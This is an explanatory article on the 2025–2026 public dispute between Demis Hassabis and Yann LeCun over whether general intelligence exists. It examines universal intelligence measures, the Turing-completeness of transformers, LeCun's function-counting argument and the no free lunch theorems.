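# The Hassabis–LeCun dispute over general intelligence, and what it implies for AGI definitions and forecasts

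## What Hassabis and LeCun said, December 2025 to March 2026

In December 2025, the prominent AI researchers Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun had said on a podcast that it does not, because human intelligence, the usual model for it, is specialized. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a much more demanding idea. Their exchange on X lasted a single day, but the argument continued from January to March 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in a paper LeCun co-wrote. The disputed term is part of "artificial general intelligence", the stated goal of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies.

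### The two men and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ, sometimes greatly. "Human-level AI" is a more neutral term for AI that matches people on the tasks people do, whether or not that range of tasks is called general.

Most of the argument about how to reach general intelligence concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. LLMs are the main kind of foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks.

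Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded DeepMind. At the time of the exchange, he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, where he led the development of Google's Gemini models. In August 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he was leaving that post. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) lists his new posts as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

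LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks. He is a professor at New York University and, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, was previously chief AI scientist of Meta's research division, FAIR. In December 2025 he was leaving Meta after twelve years. On 19 December, three days before Hassabis's post, Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun would be executive chairman of his startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and that Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, would be chief executive.

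AMI Labs aims to build world models. In a lecture at Brown, LeCun explained that a world model uses the current state of the world and an imagined action to predict the state that will result (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A system with such a model can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before choosing one.

Both men had a stake in the dispute. Hassabis ran a laboratory whose stated aim was AGI. LeCun was raising money for a company based on the premise that laboratories like Hassabis's were relying on the wrong kind of model.

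### The exchange in December

LeCun had already made this objection in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part. He said that his group at Meta did not like the term AGI because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized", and that they spoke of "advanced machine intelligence" instead. The startup later took its name from that phrase. The underlying argument is older. AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, an excerpt from an interview before that talk, has chapters on specialization and on Boolean functions, which he uses to estimate how few of all possible problems a human brain can handle.

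An interview with LeCun on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, published on 15 December 2025, set off the exchange. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, where playing well means searching a large tree of possible moves. People have too little memory and speed for this, so computers beat them easily. He also described what researchers call Moravec's paradox, that computers long ago mastered calculus and other tasks that people consider the height of intellect, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

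In the same interview he attacked the industry's plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs on more synthetic data, hiring thousands of people to correct them and adjusting the reinforcement learning. The episode's description, in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), quotes him calling the idea "complete bullshit" and saying it is "never going to work". He also called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional".

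Hassabis replied on X on 22 December, addressing only the claim about general intelligence. He called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and wrote that brains are the most complex phenomena known in the universe, "and they are in fact extremely general". He conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he thought this didn't count against generality, which for him concerns what an architecture could learn in principle, given enough time, memory and data. By that standard, he counted both human brains and AI foundation models as general.

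Hassabis also used chess to support his own view. He found it remarkable that people invented the game at all, along with "all the other aspects of modern civilization from science to 747s". Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, may not play optimally, he wrote, because his memory is finite and his time for each move is limited, but it is incredible what he can do with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. The two men's comparisons are both fair, and they are compatible. LeCun compared human play with the best play a machine can manage, while Hassabis compared it with what one would expect of an animal that did not evolve to play board games.

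LeCun answered the same day, also on X. He called the disagreement largely a matter of vocabulary, objecting to the use of "general" to mean "human-level". But he also insisted that the human mind is specialized, which Hassabis had just denied, so agreeing on a word would not have settled the dispute.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models and competes with Google, joined in that day. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, he shared Hassabis's rebuttal with the comment "Demis is right". He gave no argument of his own. His post helped turn a dispute between two researchers into general news and led LeCun to mention him in his next reply.

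### From Davos to the funding of AMI Labs

In January 2026, Hassabis and LeCun spoke at separate events in Davos. Kahn (2026) covered both in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and later gave a talk that Google sponsored. He said today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI and "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" to reach it. He listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, continuous learning, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

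LeCun, speaking at a venue called AI House, was harsher. He argued that LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, but they do not deal with the physical world, which he said was why there were no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. He described the industry as "completely LLM-pilled", with every company in Silicon Valley "digging the same trench", and said that Meta's decision to concentrate on LLMs was one reason he left.

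Kahn's article opens by attributing to both men the view that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. That matches LeCun's position but goes further than the remarks Kahn reports from Hassabis, who said that AGI would not come from models built exactly like today's. Hassabis thought the technology needed one or two more breakthroughs, not that it was a dead end. Still, the two were closer to each other that week than either was to the most optimistic people in the industry. Amodei said that AI would reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was not at Davos, had said that the world was already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence.

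The written reply to Hassabis came in late February in a paper by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), with LeCun as the third of four authors. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that human intelligence is not general and that the field should stop aiming at AGI. A passage on alternative views responds to the December posts. It says Musk and Hassabis accuse the four of conflating general with universal intelligence, though Musk had only endorsed someone else's argument. The paper rejects the charge on the grounds that humans have neither kind of intelligence. It calls the idea that brains could in principle compute anything "far from an obvious fact", and argues that even if they could, people with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

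The disagreement does not seem to have been mostly about vocabulary. Two people who differ only over a word should be able to agree once each has defined it, but Goldfeder and colleagues define both terms in much the way Hassabis does and still reject his conclusion. They also write that "semantics are extremely important" when the words name the goal of an entire field, because a wrong idea of generality can hide how such an intelligence might be built and make the goal too narrow.

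LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced on 10 March that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million), more than the €500 million target Fortune had reported in December. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion for the company, which was less than three months old, and named Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) said the funding made the company a test of LeCun's belief that LLMs fall short of human-level reasoning and autonomy.

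The description is apt, but the test had only begun. The money shows that serious investors thought world models were worth a bet, though a small one by industry standards. Speaking at Brown three weeks later, LeCun put the amount bet on LLMs at "hundreds of billions". AMI Labs' success or failure will provide little evidence about whether human intelligence is general.

### Three questions in one quarrel

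Some of the coverage missed that last distinction. Hassabis's post, as The Decoder quotes it, is about brains and what certain architectures could learn in principle, and it contains no forecast. The Decoder still took it as a signal that DeepMind was confident AGI was approaching. LeCun added to the confusion by dismissing general intelligence, LLMs and short timelines in one interview and in much the same tone. Whether humans are general, whether LLMs lead to human-level AI, and when human-level AI will arrive are separate questions, and the two men disagree to a different extent on each.

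Hassabis and LeCun flatly disagree about whether humans are general, the subject of their December posts, but very little about machines follows directly from this. LeCun, who denies that humans are general, expects machines to match people eventually and objects to calling the result general. Hassabis can hold that humans are general without thinking that present systems are close to matching them. He described foundation models as general in December and said in January that AI was nowhere near AGI. Those statements are consistent, because the first is about what an architecture could learn in principle and the second is about what existing systems can do.

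Hassabis and LeCun partly agree on whether LLMs lead to human-level AI. Both think that something is missing, and their lists overlap. Hassabis named long-term memory, reasoning and planning at Davos, and LeCun's AMI Labs says that it is building systems with persistent memory that can reason and plan. They disagree about how to fill the gaps. Hassabis spoke of a breakthrough or two on the way from today's systems to AGI, while LeCun wants a different foundation that would learn from video and other data about the physical world. AMI Labs said that its systems would "predict how situations evolve, and how actions lead to consequences", in a statement reproduced by Singapore's economic development agency, EDB. LeCun had already debated the point with another DeepMind researcher, Adam Brown, who argued that next-word prediction at a large enough scale can produce great complexity, which people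 perceive as understanding. Brown defended LLMs more directly than Hassabis did in December or January.

One man had just told the other in public that he was plain wrong, but their forecasts for AGI are closer than the insults suggest. LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "delusional", but that did not include Hassabis, who said at Davos that it would take five to ten years. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path. Hassabis is clearly the more hopeful of the two.

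## What Hassabis means by general intelligence, and how it differs from universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a term that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had helped to define. In 2007, three years before he and Hassabis started DeepMind, Legg published a formal measure of machine intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hassabis's idea of general intelligence has no such formula. He supports it with one argument about Turing machines and another about human inventions, and the second is probably better.

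### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into a single phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this mathematical, they borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. A game, a puzzle or an exam can all take this form. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

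$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. It can describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
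- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because E contains infinitely many, so they gave simpler ones more weight. They appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The weights also depend on the computer language used to write the shortest program, and Legg and Hutter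 admitted that a different language can change how agents rank.

Three environments are enough to show how the sum works. Two are games from Legg and Hutter's paper, and the third is chess, with a reward of 1 for a win. In the alternation game, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it switches. The reward is 1/4 on the second turn and halves each turn after that. In the slide game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb for no reward. On the turn after a climb, it slides down and earns 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. These rewards also halve each turn, so resting forever earns 1/16 in total and climbing at every chance earns 1/3.

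The two agents compared here are a chess machine and a quick learner. The chess machine always wins at chess but repeats one action everywhere else, and in the slide game that action is resting. The quick learner immediately spots the pattern in both simple games but always loses at chess. The complexities below are invented, and the one for chess is certainly much too low.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Chess machine's reward | Quick learner's reward |
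|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 6 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 20 | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | about 0.036 |

The learner scores about 37 times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly reasoned that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Hassabis made much the same comparison in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. He said Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than Deep Blue because Kasparov could compete with the machine and also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics.

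If the quick learner became a perfect chess player, its score on this measure would rise by about a millionth. Human weakness at chess, one of LeCun's main examples, would therefore barely affect a human's score.

How people would score overall is an open question. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but wondered whether they would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. They wrote that much of the human brain processes signals from the human senses, and so it is "quite specialised", nearly the same words LeCun used in Paris seventeen years later.

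AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it could be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. For the same reason, no one can calculate an ordinary agent's exact score, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute.

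Universal intelligence is a score for how well a particular agent performs across all computable environments. General intelligence in Hassabis's sense is a property of an architecture, and concerns only what it could learn in principle. An architecture can be general in his sense and still produce agents with poor scores if they learn too slowly. His definition doesn't require excelling at everything. On the podcast, LeCun argued somewhat as if "general" did mean that, since he treated humans' losses to computers at chess as evidence that human intelligence isn't general.

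### The argument from Turing machines

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Alan Turing, who described it in 1936, argued that it could carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by rule. A system is Turing-complete if it can do whatever a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview of Hassabis by the Google executive James Manyika, give a fuller version of the argument that Hassabis had posted on X. Put together, it runs as follows:

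1. A Turing-complete architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. Human brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines.
3. So both are general, even though any finite system has to specialize to some degree.

Learning requires more than Turing completeness. A Turing-complete machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the right program from examples. Legg and Hutter give an example from intelligence tests. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. A Turing-complete machine can compute either rule, but being Turing-complete doesn't make it favour the sensible one.

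Hassabis could reply that learning is itself a computation, so a Turing-complete machine can run a learning program too. This is correct, and with unlimited time even a very crude program would work. It could try all possible programs, shortest first, running each for a few steps at a time, until one reproduced the data. But the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them. Any laptop can run this search, so the premise is true only in a sense that makes every ordinary computer a general learner. A brain's impressive ability to learn useful things from limited data within a lifetime does not follow from Turing-completeness.

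In the same interview, Hassabis explains why learning works in practice. He argues that most things in nature have a stable structure that has survived over time, so a neural network can learn the pattern and skip most of the search. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes were plausible, so it had to consider only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. This explains AlphaFold's success well, but it supports only the claim that neural networks may be able to learn most of what has natural structure, not that they can learn everything computable.

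### Brains and transformers as Turing machines

The second premise is easy to defend when applied to people. A person with enough pens and paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine by hand, and LeCun conceded this in his reply on X. The person needs the paper because a Turing machine has unlimited memory and a brain does not. In a later interview, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Sequoia Interview with Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis was slightly more cautious, saying that brains are probably some form of approximate Turing machine.

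But a 1980s home computer with unlimited disks would pass the same test, and nobody calls it intelligent. Deep Blue's processors could also have run any other program, given enough memory. Hassabis still told his Stanford audience that the system was missing something, so he was judging it by a different standard.

Theorems about what foundation models can compute depend heavily on their assumptions. Most LLMs are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier words in a text when predicting the next one. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that an older design, the recurrent network, can simulate a Turing machine, and Pérez and colleagues later proved the same for transformers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the transformer proof: numbers of unlimited precision, a suitable way of encoding each word's position, and "hard" attention,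 which considers only the best matches. Real models usually round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer and spread their attention beyond the best matches.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, analyzed transformers much closer to real models. They proved that a transformer with soft attention and coarse rounding can simulate a Turing machine if it writes out its intermediate steps. The network has to grow with the number of steps, but only logarithmically. By their calculation, a common 16-bit format would be precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any real machine will process.

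Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, pointed out that most proofs of transformers' Turing completeness use a different transformer for each maximum input length. They proved that no single transformer of a widely used design, with finite precision, can do even ordinary arithmetic on inputs of every length. As the input grows, the rounded signals that mark each word's position start to repeat, and some attention weights round to zero. Even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one symbol shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, so the network cannot confidently distinguish two very long sums that differ by one digit.

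Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent can be Turing-complete if it runs transformers in a loop with simple tools and an external memory. Much like people, transformers therefore seem limited on their own but able to compute anything computable with unlimited notes. Hassabis's word "approximate" is fair if it covers both cases.

These theorems establish that suitable network weights exist, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge this and tested it by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that kept their context short by periodically summarizing their work reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that worked in one long chain failed once the chain passed a certain length. Larger models handled long chains better, but doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference. Brösamle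 and Eckstein add that transformers are hard to train even on some simpler tasks that they can perform in theory. The experiments therefore also show the gap between running a program and learning one, which weakens Hassabis's first premise.

### The reply that humans are general in neither sense

Even if both premises were sound, they would establish only a weak form of generality. Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialize, citing the no free lunch theorem, but his definition sets no limit on how much. A creature that could learn almost nothing in practice would still count as general if it could follow written rules with a pen. By the same reasoning, no human failure could count against human generality. This is why LeCun's chess example doesn't undermine Hassabis's claim, and it is also a good reason to doubt that his definition captures what people mean by intelligence.

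Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues made a related objection in their February paper, when they denied that humans have either general or universal intelligence. They are right that people cannot act intelligently in every computable environment, but Hassabis never said that they could. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also sets no threshold, so people have some score on it even if they are far from the top. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as a goal for AI because strong ability on so many tasks would need unlimited resources, and because they think it emphasizes ability over adaptability. The objection about adaptability seems mistaken, because although Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition, they noted that it does test how quickly an agent learns from past data.

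Goldfeder and colleagues rely on human limits that Hassabis's definition sets aside, so their objection cannot refute him. It works better as an argument for a different definition. For comparing minds that exist, what they can learn under real limits is more informative than what they could learn without any, so Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument for that purpose.

### The argument from invention

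Hassabis's other argument is based on what people have invented with the brains of hunter-gatherers, and it does not depend on Turing machines. None of our ancestors survived by designing aircraft, so natural selection cannot have shaped the brain specifically for that task. Some of the abilities it did shape must therefore carry over to very different problems.

This is evidence about real brains, with limited memory and short lives. It also distinguishes people from home computers and Deep Blue, which the argument from Turing machines fails to do. It challenges LeCun's account of human intelligence, which he calls "not general at all" in LeCun and Manyika and describes as what evolution selected as useful for survival. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Quantum physics does not fit easily into that range.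 Stretching the range to include whatever people turn out to be good at would make the claim circular, which is the fault that Goldfeder and colleagues find in those who call humans general. Their reply to Hassabis deals with Turing machines and does not mention inventions.

Hassabis and Manyika count toolmaking as part of the case for human generality. Hassabis says the brain can learn almost anything, especially because people can build tools and machines to help them. One of LeCun's examples against human generality can also support this case. He told Manyika that if human intelligence were general, nobody could buy a thirty-dollar gadget that beats them at chess. But people designed that gadget, overcoming their weakness at searching through chess moves by building something that is good at it. That ability is a kind of generality that their own chess results do not show.

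The argument also has weaknesses. Many engineers designed the 747, relying on computers and centuries of written knowledge, so the example may owe as much to culture as to the architecture of the brain. The argument also counts only successes. We cannot list the problems that no human mind can frame, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that we do not perceive our own blind spots. Human inventions are strong evidence that our range is wide and extends well beyond what evolution selected for, but they are not evidence that we could learn anything computable.

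If Hassabis relied on this argument from invention, he would also have to give up part of his December claim. On X, he put brains and foundation models in the same class, which fits the argument from Turing machines but not the argument from invention, at least as he saw the models of the time. In his interview with Manyika, he said that they lacked true creativity because they could solve difficult problems but could not come up with a beautiful or meaningful new conjecture. The models were therefore not yet general by the standard that made people general.

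## LeCun's case that humans are specialized: counting functions, and the no free lunch theorem

LeCun supports his claim that human intelligence is specialized with a mathematical argument and examples of things people do badly. He counts the possible visual tasks and concludes that a brain could perform almost none of them, but this does little to weaken Hassabis's position. The examples are more modest and more informative about human brains.

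### Counting functions

LeCun made the calculation in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted by AI Podcast Clips. Fridman had objected that people can learn in many domains, and LeCun answered with what he called "a quasi-mathematical demonstration". About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, a visual task such as "Is there a cat?" is a Boolean function, a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of a million signals.

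With two fibres there are four patterns. A rule answers yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Three fibres give eight patterns and 256 rules. A million fibres give 2^(1,000,000) patterns, or about 10^301,030, and so about 2^(10^301,030) rules. In the interview, LeCun misspoke and gave 2^(1,000,000) as the number of functions, when it is the number of patterns.

LeCun had told Fridman that "we are ridiculously specialized," and he used the argument again in his December reply to Hassabis on X, this time with the correct figure and an estimate for the brain. He assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each takes 32 bits to describe. That makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a brain could represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different rules, a negligible fraction of the 2^(10^301,030) possible ones.

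The arithmetic is right, and the rough estimate of 32 bits hardly matters. A brain of that capacity could not represent every rule for even 52 fibres, and one with a thousand times the capacity could not do so for 62.

But the same is true of every other finite machine. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, would fail at 266 fibres. By this count, the machines that LeCun hopes to build would be ridiculously specialized too. LeCun's count shows that a finite brain can't represent every possible function, but Hassabis never claimed that it could. Hassabis's claim assumed enough memory, and a learner with unlimited memory could use a table to store the answer to every pattern.

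Most of the functions that a brain cannot represent are also not tasks in any ordinary sense, because nobody could write them down or set them as exam questions. "Is there a cat?" describes a rule in a few words, but a typical function of a million inputs has no description much shorter than its full table of 10^301,030 answers. There are far more functions than short descriptions, so fewer than one function in 10³⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than its table.

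Someone could imitate a randomly chosen function on a small scale by flipping a coin for each of a thousand pictures and recording yes or no. A person could memorize those answers, but no learner of any kind could predict the answer for the next picture better than chance. A person's failure to predict it therefore wouldn't be evidence of a limitation specific to humans.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a version of the challenge that is fairer because it uses Turing machines, which at least have descriptions that someone could write down. It calls humans "very far from being general intelligences" because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict it either.

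A rule with a short description can still be hard to learn. A modern cipher fits on a few pages of code, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. Nobody knows how a person or a machine could learn the rule "encrypt the picture and answer yes if the first bit is 1" from examples alone. The best evidence that humans are specialized would therefore be tasks that other learners can master but people cannot.

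### What people do badly

As one example, LeCun described to Fridman a hypothetical operation that cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that scrambles the fibres, always in the same way. Even if a surgeon did this to an infant, he said, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from two adjacent points in the world would arrive far apart in the brain.

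The scrambling destroys no information, and a list of which fibre goes where would take up about 2.5 megabytes, so someone could actually pose this task. A learner with no built-in assumption about neighbours would do equally well on scrambled and normal images, but it would need more examples of normal ones than a learner that had the assumption. The brain's wiring thus helps with one kind of problem and hinders it on another, which is what specialization means. LeCun offered no experimental data, but his prediction is plausible. The scrambling argument is better than the count because it identifies a particular bias in the brain that another learner need not share.

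His chess example shows a different limit, a shortage of speed and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that even Magnus Carlsen is not "actually any good at chess", because a modern computer can easily run a program that plays far better. By that standard, though, a chess program would stop being good once a better one appeared. People cannot reach the highest level of chess, but they can learn the game. If "general" means being able to learn many different things reasonably well, chess is evidence for human generality.

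Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. Some blind people learn to detect objects from the echoes of their own tongue clicks, but much less precisely than a bat. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists bats' sonar, calculators and chess programs as examples of superhuman performance in narrow domains, which he contrasts with general intelligence. Bostrom's examples are almost the same as LeCun's, but he saw no conflict between them and the idea of general intelligence.

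Evolution may explain Moravec's paradox, the pattern that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that our most innate skills are the ones our ancestors most needed to survive, and these need not be simple. We don't notice how hard walking is because evolved mechanisms handle most of it.

This is good evidence that brains have a lot of special-purpose equipment. It is weaker evidence against generality, because people learn to do many of the things they find hard. LeCun notes in LeCun and Manyika that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in logarithm tables, a job that computers now do much better. Those mathematicians were slow, but they did the work without any brain area that evolved for logarithms. The tasks called "easy" for computers were not always easy for them, either. LeCun recalled in the interview that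 The Decoder covered that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years, but it took about thirty.

### The no free lunch theorem

Both sides of the dispute cite the no free lunch theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against every definition of AGI that claims true generality. Hassabis cited it when he conceded that finite systems must specialize.

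Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search a finite set of options for the best one. An algorithm tests one option at a time and can use the results so far to choose the next. They proved that for any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂:

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

- f is a problem, meaning a table that gives each option a score. The sum covers every possible table and counts each one once.
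- m is the number of different options that the algorithm has tested.
- d is the sequence of scores it has found in those m tests.
- P is the probability of finding that sequence.

Over all possible problems, then, any sequence of scores is as likely with one algorithm as with another. Every algorithm, including random search, therefore has the same average on any measure that depends only on the scores it finds.

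Three boxes are enough to check this. Each box, A, B or C, is either empty or holds a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens A and then B, and another opens C and then B. The first fails only if A and B are both empty, and the second only if C and B are both empty. Each of these happens in two arrangements, so each searcher finds a prize in six of the eight, and no other order would do better.

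David Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples a year earlier. Suppose a learner has opened A and B, found both empty and must guess what is in C. Two arrangements remain possible, one with a prize in C and one without. The rule "expect the same again" is right in one arrangement and "expect a change" in the other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the general result that, for any given level of error, all learning algorithms have that error in the same number of possible situations.

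These results depend on averaging over all arrangements. If there is always exactly one prize and it is always in A or B, the searcher who starts with A never fails, while the other fails half the time. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe the exact condition for a tie when every problem in a set is equally likely. The set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the scores of any problem in it always produces another problem in it. A set with one prize meets this condition if the prize can be in any of the three boxes, but not if it can only be in A or B. They report that the problem classes people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. If someone shuffled the heights on a map of the Alps, for example, the result would not look like a map of any real landscape.

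In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says the theorems are not an argument for assuming that all problems are equally likely. He calls that assumption a tool for proving other results. But Wolpert and Macready also warned that the presence of structure in real problems does not by itself justify choosing any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to reflect the structure those problems actually have.

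That warning supports part of LeCun's case. A brain that learns well must have built-in assumptions that suit the world, and Hassabis agrees. The theorem does not establish how narrow those assumptions have to be. A learner that expects simple patterns to continue will do worse than average on many possible problems, but those problems could all be random-looking tables that nobody ever encounters. The learner could still do well at chess, French and plumbing, because the theorem does not imply a trade-off among those three.

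The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes this point against the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. The post grants that no mind can be the best at everything, but points out that the sacrifices can fall on tasks that don't matter. It adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which would be odd if each ability came at the expense of the rest.

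Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. They write that a system that spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, because Wolpert and Macready set no limit on energy or computing time and counted only how many options an algorithm tests. The energy argument works if the tasks have nothing in common, so that effort spent on one does not help with the others, but one learner can handle many tasks if they share enough structure.

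### How much structure real problems share

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and two colleagues (2023) investigated how much structure real problems share. All four work at New York University, as does LeCun. They measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The data's compressed size gives an upper limit on this length. Legg and Hutter use the same measure to weight environments.

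They trained neural networks to predict the labels in a dataset, such as what each photograph shows, and used the predictions to compress the labels. A label that the network considers likely takes few bits to store. The total also includes the bits needed to store the network, so memorizing the labels in the network would save no space. The labels of two standard photograph collections compressed, as did those of most of the data tables they tried. Random labels would not, so these problems are very unlike the typical problem in the theorem.

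One of their experiments bears directly on LeCun's scrambled optic nerve example. Convolutional networks, which LeCun pioneered, are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, as he says the visual cortex is. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well. Their errors were close to a mathematical limit calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a general preference for simple rules explains almost all of this success.

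So a design meant for pictures can work on data that violates its main assumption, which shows that a learner with specialized wiring can still learn a wide range of things. This does not refute LeCun's prediction about scrambled vision, since he expected only that the child would see less well.

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, especially in the largest version of the model. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than complicated ones.

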